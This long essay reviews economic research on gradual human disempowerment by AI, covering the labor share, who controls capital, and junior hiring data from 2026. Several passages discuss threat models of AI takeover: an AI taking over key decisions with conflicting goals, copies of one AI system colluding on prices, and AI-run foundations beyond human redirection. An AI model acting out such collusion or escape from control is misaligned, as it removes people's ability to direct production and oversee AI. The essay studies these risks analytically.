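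The share of purchases that people decide also detects when a system sends goods without asking. But it counts all delegation as a loss, even when an AI assistant buys exactly what a family would have chosen. It can also overstate influence. In Rothenberg's example, television viewers think they influence programs by choosing what to watch, but sponsors respond to how much of their product people buy. Similarly, a manager who approves every AI recommendation without understanding it would count as deciding.

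The measure closest to Sen's effective power, and to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by influence, is how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different. It correctly counts faithful delegation as human influence, since an obedient assistant would buy different groceries if the family's tastes changed. To handle the other cases, researchers would need to ask whose wishes affected the outcome and where those wishes came from.

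Human influence is also the hardest to measure, because national accounts don't show what would have been produced if people had wanted something different. Researchers could study sudden changes in what people want, such as a food scare, a boycott or an unexpected vote, and see how far production follows. They would need to study large changes as well as small ones, because an economy might replace coffee with tea within weeks but keep building data centers that most people opposed. Comfortable people may rarely demand changes that large, so they could lose the power to make them years before anyone noticed.

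## What the economic models leave out

Economists could model the influence missing from national accounts, but most of their models of advanced AI assume that AI systems own nothing, that human owners control every company, and that governments go on enforcing the same laws. In a February 2026 essay, Kulveit argues that economists who work this way are assuming answers to questions they have not asked. He wants them to state whether the AI systems in their models are agents, whether those systems consume or own capital, and what kind of government could exist alongside such an economy.

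### How much depends on the assumptions

An economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to include. Economists sometimes reach a conclusion by intuition and then look for a model that produces it. The conclusion may be true, but an economist with different intuitions could have found equally sound mathematics for a different conclusion.

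Users of *GATE* can change how well AI and human work complement each other, how large the returns to research are and how efficient hardware can become, but every run still assumes that a benevolent planner directs the economy for one household.

Kulveit accepts economic work that considers everything that might overturn its result, including military technology and political theory, or that answers a small question and says clearly where the answer applies. He objects to presenting the answer to a small question as a forecast, as he thinks Acemoglu does in estimating AI's effect on productivity and Trammell and Patel do in their essay on inequality. He gives Acemoglu's central assumptions roughly a one in a thousand chance of holding, and Trammell and Patel's one in a hundred, but doesn't show how he reached either figure. He exempts Korinek, although Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios assume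 that one household owns every machine. His complaint therefore seems to be less about simple models than about how economists present them.

To illustrate the danger, he imagines an analysis that ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse its conclusion. If the usual view of each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6 percent

This multiplication requires the ten considerations to be independent, and a mistake about any one of them must be enough to overturn the conclusion. Neither condition is likely to hold. AI systems that owned property would probably also be consumers, and might influence governments too, so the usual assumptions would tend to fail together. The result changes a great deal under other conditions:

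| How the ten considerations behave | Chance that the conclusion holds |
|---|---|
| Independent, and any mistake overturns the conclusion | 0.6% |
| Independent, and each mistake has a one in four chance of overturning it | 35% |
| Two independent groups of five, each right or wrong together | 36% |
| All ten right or wrong together | 60% |

The 60 percent figure is only an illustration. The calculation is a good reason to demand a list of assumptions, but readers can't use it to judge how much to trust any particular paper.

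Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, multiply probabilities in a way that does not require independence. They start with the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Next comes the chance that, having arrived, it takes over the main decisions, and then the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it does. If its goals are good at first, there is also a chance that it later fails to correct them when circumstances change. With 50 percent at every step, the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is

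0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19 percent

These numbers are also illustrative, since Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps. But each probability has a definite meaning, so a critic can dispute one and recalculate the total.

### Capital, labor and machines that decide

The distinction between capital and labor works well for farmers and tractors. A tractor is property that makes few decisions and cannot learn a new job, while farmers belong to nobody and their number changes slowly. Kulveit points out that the distinction was already unclear in slave economies, where the law treated enslaved workers as property. AI systems blur it again because companies can own and manufacture them like tractors, but the systems learn, decide and invent as people do.

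Some recent papers still treat AI as a kind of capital. *AI and the Economy* (2026) represents it as a growing capital stock that also raises productivity, and *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models it as a separate stock from ordinary capital. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) describes the traditional view that capital has so far produced nothing unless labor employs it. An AI system that could run a factory by itself would no longer fit that description.

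Economics already has an alternative. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, classify inputs by what they do instead of by whether they are human. Hardware performs physical actions and includes muscles, machines and computers. Software provides the instructions and includes human thought as well as computer programs:

Y = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

Production needs both hardware, which includes physical labor (L) and physical capital (K), and software, which includes human cognitive work (H) and digital software (Ψ). Machines can replace physical labor, and programs can replace human cognitive work once AI is good enough. The standard model of capital and labor is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking.

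The formula from the two-task economy shows what difference this makes if hardware and software are its two inputs and people do no physical work:

| Stage | Hardware | Software | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10, all human | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| More ordinary machines | 100 | 10, all human | 9.1 | 8.3 | 91% |
| More machines, running AI | 100 | 100, of which 10 human | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |

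Hardware grows by the same amount in both lower rows. If the added hardware is ordinary machines, human thought becomes scarce and wages more than triple. If the machines also run AI, output grows tenfold and wages stay where they started. A model with one kind of capital and a fixed elasticity has one of these outcomes built in.

Growiec and colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues, conclude that the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over physical work, can't show what happens when they take over mental work as well.

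They also apply the framework to US data for 1968 to 2019, when digital software grew by 4.8 percent a year and human cognitive work by 2.8 percent. Cognitive work accounted for 42 percent of economic growth and software for 28 percent, though software's contribution rises to 47 percent if they allow for changes in what people do within each occupation. They treat cognitive work and software as complements over this period, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.36 chosen to fit the data. The prediction that labor's share will fall toward zero therefore comes from their assumption that AI will eventually do every essential task, rather than from a trend in these figures.

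The framework describes how AI adds to output but not who receives the income, and Growiec and colleagues call it too simple to address inequality or alignment. In the bottom row of the table, 95 percent of output goes to the owners of the machines if people own the AI. If AI systems could keep their earnings, part of that 95 percent would be AI wages, but output would be the same. Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which counts AI workers as labor, also allows explosive growth. So abandoning the division between capital and labor matters less for predicting growth than for predicting who benefits.

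### Counting agents and firms

Models of competition start with a number of independent firms, but firms can copy, split and merge AI systems. Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of a product at price P, and each unit costs 10 to make. In a standard model where nine firms choose their output independently, the price is 19 and total profit is 729. If copies of one AI system run all nine firms and coordinate perfectly, the price rises to 55 and total profit to 2,025, although official statistics would still count nine firms.

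Economists have long studied collusion and can analyze both competition and collusion among copies of an AI system, but they don't know when the copies would act together. Identical code does not guarantee that they would, because a copy working to maximize one company's profit could still undercut the others.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys open questions about how AI agents might change markets and organizations. It cites Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs. Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves can sustain cooperation in a game played once, where ordinary players would betray each other. Copies of the same program might therefore collude without exchanging messages.

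In 1937, Ronald Coase explained the size of firms by arguing that a company does a job itself when managing the work costs less than finding, bargaining with and checking an outside supplier. Suppose a carmaker makes its own seats because managing the production of each one costs $8, while dealing with a supplier would cost $10. If AI cuts the cost of dealing with suppliers by 90 percent and the cost of management by half, the costs become $1 and $4, so the carmaker buys its seats instead. If the reductions are reversed, dealing with a supplier costs $5 and management costs 80 cents, so the carmaker keeps making them. Coase's theory therefore can't predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller without measurements of both costs.

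Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's work on ownership, which Hadfield and Koh also cite, is closer to the question of control. In their theory, owning an asset means having the right to decide how to use it when no contract covers the situation. An owner who always had to accept an AI manager's decision then would no longer own the asset in this sense, even if she were still the registered shareholder. One reader of Kulveit's essay similarly suggests treating AI systems as contractors that know more than their clients, a situation economists study in principal-agent theory.

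### Economic power, politics and culture

Most growth models treat laws and property rights as fixed, although both depend on who holds power. In the disempowerment argument, people who lose income also lose political influence, and then lose the policies that protected their income, which reduces their income further.

Economists have good tools for the political half of this loop. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in Western countries extended the vote because they feared revolution. Promising future redistribution would not have been credible, because the elites could break the promise once the danger passed. Extending the vote let people keep demanding redistribution. AI surveillance and armed drones would weaken the threat of revolution, as Drago and Laine fear. Acemoglu and Robinson also model coups, which are more relevant to countries where people already vote. Acemoglu's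 estimate of AI's effect on productivity includes none of this, though few economists know the subject better. The omission is reasonable in a narrow estimate but would be a serious gap in a forecast of how people will live.

A toy model shows what economists would need to measure. Suppose machines do all the work, and the public's share of national income changes each decade according to

next share = v + f × current share

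Here v is the share of income that votes and laws secure for the public however poor it becomes, and f is the fraction of its current share that the public can protect with its economic power. Suppose f is one-half and the public starts with 60 percent of income. If v is 30 percent, the public keeps its 60 percent. If v is 6 percent, its share falls to 36, 24 and 18 percent over three decades and eventually settles at 12. If v is zero, its share approaches zero. Whether feedback between money and politics disempowers people therefore depends on how much protection they have that doesn't depend on money.

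Culture is harder to model, but economists have begun to do so. Kulveit points to Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier's models of how people pass on their preferences. Economists could add AI systems to these models as an influence alongside parents and schools.

In *Rethinking the economics of AI*, Spencer (2026) blames the neglect of power on economists' isolation from other social sciences. He welcomes the 2023 book in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson showed how owners steered technology toward their own interests, but notes that they do not refer to Harry Braverman or Stephen Marglin, whose 1974 work is a standard reference outside mainstream economics for how employers use technology to deskill and disempower workers. He also thinks they return too quickly to formal models in which people trade freely and as equals.

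Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to steer AI toward tasks that make workers more useful. Spencer replies that this will achieve little while ownership stays the same. He favors giving workers more say in company decisions, as Germany does through codetermination, or having them jointly own their firms.

Spencer's criticism of the literature is fair, but most of it concerns employers who still need workers. A fully automated company would have no employees to take part in its decisions. Joint ownership would protect workers better, because a former worker could keep her shares after her job disappeared. He also observes that economists long treated work as a sacrifice made for money, and only recently began to count the loss of work as a harm in itself.

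### Which conclusions would change

In a comment on Kulveit's essay, a reader asked for examples of models whose conclusions fail once AI systems become consumers or influence people's preferences. The reader thought that predictions of explosive growth and a falling human labor share would still hold.

In the hardware and software table, output and the human labor share are the same no matter who owns the AI. Similarly, in Growiec and Prettner's paper, full automation produces rapid growth, but whether people benefit depends on the AI's goals.

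The paper treats high-level decisions as a bottleneck task, which implies that growth cannot explode while people keep making those decisions. The argument is convincing for decisions that people must approve every hour, but less so for choosing goals. A board that meets four times a year need not slow down a factory, provided it can tell whether the factory is doing what the board asked.

Conclusions about people's welfare are much less secure. In the economy that invested 60 percent of its output and grew by 25 percent a year, output rose from 100 to 931 in ten years, and households consumed 373 of the 931. Suppose households instead received and consumed only 5 percent of output, and AI systems or companies beyond human control used the rest, still investing 60 percent of total output. Households would consume 47, even though growth and the labor share would be unchanged. A Japanese summary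 of *An Economy of AI Agents* reports that even a standard model of competitive markets can have an equilibrium in which machines multiply and human consumption approaches zero.

The reader later reduced Kulveit's objections to two assumptions that Trammell and Patel make: that AI systems will be aligned, and that law, democracy and markets will survive. The reader agreed that Trammell and Patel should have stated these, but saw no need to list ten. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a short account of his research, Growiec states a similar condition, writing that his predictions about work and the labor share hold only if misaligned AI does not cause an existential catastrophe first.

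Kulveit replied that "aligned" is too vague when the subject is who gets what. He imagines a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because people would be less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps its inventions and reinvests the income. Nobody can redirect the money, not even the philanthropist if he changes his mind. The AI systems do what he asked, yet no living person receives the income or has any influence over it.

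Unlike the automated company that reinvested all its earnings, the foundation has no owners who could demand a dividend. If there were enough such foundations, people could end up owning very little, even if every AI system was obedient and nobody broke the law.

### Claims that economists could test

Several of these additions are precise enough to model and test. Researchers could compare experimental markets in which copies of one AI system set prices with markets in which different systems do. Higher prices among the copies would support the worry that counting sellers overstates competition. Economists could also compare companies that require human approval for major decisions with similar companies that don't. If both groups grew equally fast, competition would put less pressure on people to delegate than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

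The political loop is harder to test because influence and income affect each other. Economists would need to find cases where the public's share of income fell for reasons unrelated to politics, perhaps after a mineral discovery, and then follow taxes, public spending and voting rights for decades. If the disempowerment argument is right, v in the toy model should be low, meaning that votes and laws protect people poorly once they lose economic power. Governments could also record how much capital belongs to foundations and trusts whose purposes no living person can change.

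Other claims are still too vague to test. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to drift away from human interests, but without an agreed measure of those interests, almost any change in taste could count as evidence. Kulveit also writes that most economic modeling of the world after AGI is "irrelevant or actively misleading". To test that, he would need to name a conclusion from those models, the assumption it depends on, and the result he expects when that assumption changes.

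## What the data show so far

In 2026 the US labor share fell to its lowest level on record, which fits the third step of the disempowerment argument. This only weakly supports the argument as a whole, because most of the decline since 2000 came before generative AI, and economists disagree about its size and cause.

### The labor share in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues write that the labor share stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. One of Karabarbounis's preferred measures is consistent with this, at about 62 percent for 2019, but the two measures that made headlines in 2026 are much lower.

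One measure of labor's share of output comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, and excludes government, nonprofits and owner-occupied housing. Labor's share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). In September 2026 the bureau put it at 52.8 percent for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

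The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) then reported another record low in November, of 53.0 percent. This was higher than the previous low as first reported, but the bureau had since revised the second-quarter figure upward. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), the St. Louis Federal Reserve's online copy of the series, gives the share as an index (2017 = 100), which was 94.4 in the second quarter and 93.7 in the third. If 93.7 corresponds to 53.0 percent, the second-quarter share is now about 53.4 percent. By the same calculation, the share fell by 0.9 percentage points in the year to the third quarter, so a single revision can be more than half as large as a year's change.

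The index also implies a labor share of about 56.5 percent in 2017, so roughly two-thirds of the fall since 2000 had happened by then, five years before ChatGPT appeared. At the average pace since 2000, the share would take about another 130 years to reach zero. That isn't evidence against the disempowerment argument, which doesn't predict a steady pace. In Korinek and Suh's model, most of the fall comes late.

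The other measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is GDP counted as income. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report on Commerce Department data, puts it at 49.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026, down from about 58 percent in 1970. Karabarbounis's figures give 53 percent for 2019. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure is low partly because it excludes self-employed people's earnings from labor income.

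### Disputes over size and cause

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts self-employed people's work but has to guess what it is worth, so it assumes they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If employees earn $45 an hour, the Bureau treats a self-employed consultant who makes $100 an hour as earning $45 for her work and $55 as a return on capital. It also treats an Uber driver who makes $20 an hour as earning $45 for his work, and counts the $25 difference as a loss on his car.

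Karabarbounis also discusses business owners who relabel wages as profit. Suppose a dentist who owns her practice makes $300,000 a year. If she takes it all as salary, it counts as labor income. If she takes $100,000 as salary and the rest as profit, perhaps to pay less tax, two-thirds of her income moves from labor to capital. A fall in the labor share from such relabeling would have no bearing on disempowerment, since she treats the same patients and they need her as much as before.

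Depreciation can also lower labor's measured share. Suppose a country produces 100, pays wages of 55 and loses 15 to wear and obsolescence. Labor receives 55 percent of gross output and 65 percent of output net of depreciation. If firms then switch to servers that wear out quickly, so that output rises to 105 and depreciation to 20, labor's share of gross output drops to 52 percent. Its share of net output is still 65 percent, and the owners of the servers earn no more after depreciation than before. Both record lows in 2026 are shares of gross totals.

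Relabeling and depreciation probably don't account for the whole decline in labor's share, and economists also disagree about its causes. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) lists weaker unions, factory jobs moving abroad, automation and possibly AI. Karabarbounis argues that the effect on welfare depends mostly on whether the cause is better technology or market power.

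The bureau's September figures suggest that labor's share of business-sector income fell by about 3 percent in the latest year, or between one and two percentage points. Hourly compensation rose by 3.5 percent and output per hour by 2.1 percent, so the labor cost of a unit of output rose by 1.4 percent, while its price rose by 4.7 percent. About two-thirds of the fall in labor's share came from productivity growth that did not reach workers' pay, and the rest from prices rising faster than pay.

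Automation could explain the productivity part, and market power could explain the price part, but neither explanation is certain. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* notes that the war in Iran had pushed oil and gas prices to their highest in years. Higher oil prices raise American oil companies' profits even if their technology and number of competitors stay the same.

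Labor's share of income is shrinking, but the average worker's pay has roughly kept up with consumer prices. After inflation, hourly compensation fell by 0.1 percent in the year to the second quarter and rose by 1.0 percent in the year to the third, while productivity grew by about 2 percent in both periods.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

An average for all workers could hide the first people AI displaces. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for them in records from the payroll company ADP. The researchers followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

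The paper found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), which is the gap the paper reports. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

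The gap was 15 percent by the same measure in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay has hardly adjusted, so wage data alone would not have shown this change. The losses are concentrated in jobs where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

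Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed before the paper's headline figure changed from 16 percent.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

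Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring may be due to working from home. The same office jobs are exposed to both, and the two rankings of occupations by exposure have a correlation of 0.77. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work predict similar falls, of around 5 percentage points, in the share of new hires who are junior. When both are in the same regression, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

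They also checked what employers did, since exposure only measures what an occupation makes possible. Among firms and regions with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer junior workers.

The timing also suggests that remote work caused part of the decline. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. By 2025 it was 8 to 11 points below, according to Fortune (2026), so around half of the fall came before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who finds lower pay for new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. Moneywise's *NY Fed research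 finds you're more likely to get a remote job* reports a rough estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of a rise in youth unemployment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. Remote work also does not easily explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, or why it depends on how people use AI. But the two papers measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the number of young people employed, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hires, using data that end in 2025. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI is a plausible cause of the more recent decline.

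The effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring are hard to separate because both can make training a bad investment. In Lambert and Schindler's model, firms hire juniors partly for what they will be worth once they have learned the job. Suppose a firm loses $10,000 on a trainee at first but gains $30,000 later if she learns the job, and she has a 50 percent chance of learning it. The expected gain is $15,000, which exceeds the initial loss, so the firm hires her. If remote work cuts her chance of learning to 30 percent, the expected gain drops to $9,000 and the firm doesn't hire her. The expected gain also drops to $9,000 if her chance stays at 50 percent but the firm expects AI to take over senior work soon, reducing the later gain to $18,000.

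When the firm anticipates AI, this is the employer's side of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. None of these studies tests whether employers think this way. Researchers could start by asking firms how long they expect to need experienced staff.

Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent gap, it would barely affect the labor share. If young workers in exposed jobs would otherwise have earned 2 percent of all pay, losing 19 percent of those jobs would lower total pay by less than 0.4 percent and the labor share by about 0.2 percentage points. AI use has also grown much faster than any measured effect on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers report using AI. A Danish study cited by Lambert and Schindler linked surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

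### Consumption and investment

Production had not visibly shifted away from consumers by 2025. According to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, consumer spending made up about 70 percent of GDP that year but accounted for about 82 percent of its growth, so consumption grew slightly faster than output.

A boom in data centers could change the consumption share without changing anyone's consumption. Suppose an economy about the size of America's has output of $30 trillion, of which households consume 70 percent and firms invest 18 percent. Firms then build another $600 billion of data centers, while households buy the same amount as before. If firms make everything at home with idle resources, output rises to $30.6 trillion, investment's share rises to 19.6 percent, and consumption's falls to 68.6 percent. If they import everything, output stays at $30 trillion because the extra imports cancel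 out the extra investment, so investment's share rises to 20 percent and consumption's stays at 70 percent.

The stock of machines can stay flat even when investment is high. If firms spend $600 billion a year on servers that last five years, then after five years the entire sum goes to replacing old ones.

The national accounts also don't record what data centers are used for. A data center that runs a tutoring service and one that designs chips for other data centers both count as investment. As in the growth models, a rise in investment could therefore come from owners saving for later or from companies pursuing growth as an end in itself.

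### Observations that would separate the positions

The table compares the disempowerment argument with two views from economics. In the first, machines can do all the work that growth depends on, but people still own and direct them. Restrepo holds one version of this view, and Trammell and Patel hold another. In the second, human work remains necessary to the economy, as in some of Jones and Tonetti's cases, or people still want it, as Imas expects. Smith's argument about scarce compute falls between the two because it implies that wages are good but labor's share of income is small.

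The disempowerment argument and the view that owners stay in control differ mainly on whether people can still redirect production, and official figures are weakest on that question.

| Observation | Gradual disempowerment | Full automation, owners in control | Lasting need or demand for human work | Does anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Falls toward zero | Falls toward zero | Settles well above zero, and may rise | Yes, every quarter |
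| Real wages | May rise for years; could later fall behind the cost of land and energy | Level off near the cost of the compute that could do the work, possibly after a fall | Rise, at least for workers whom machines cannot replace | Yes, but pay statistics omit people who have stopped working |
| Human consumption as a share of output | Falls, and people cannot raise it again | May fall while owners save, but rises when they choose | No large, lasting fall | Household consumption, yes; people's ability to raise it, no |
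| Concentration of ownership | Could go either way among people, while more capital escapes any owner's control | Rises sharply unless governments tax or redistribute capital | Rises less, because people can still save from wages | Household wealth, yes; capital that no living person can redirect, no |
| Purchases decided by AI | Rise, and stop responding to what people want | Rise, but follow the owners' wishes | May rise, but follow people's wishes | No: surveys of AI use count users, not decisions |
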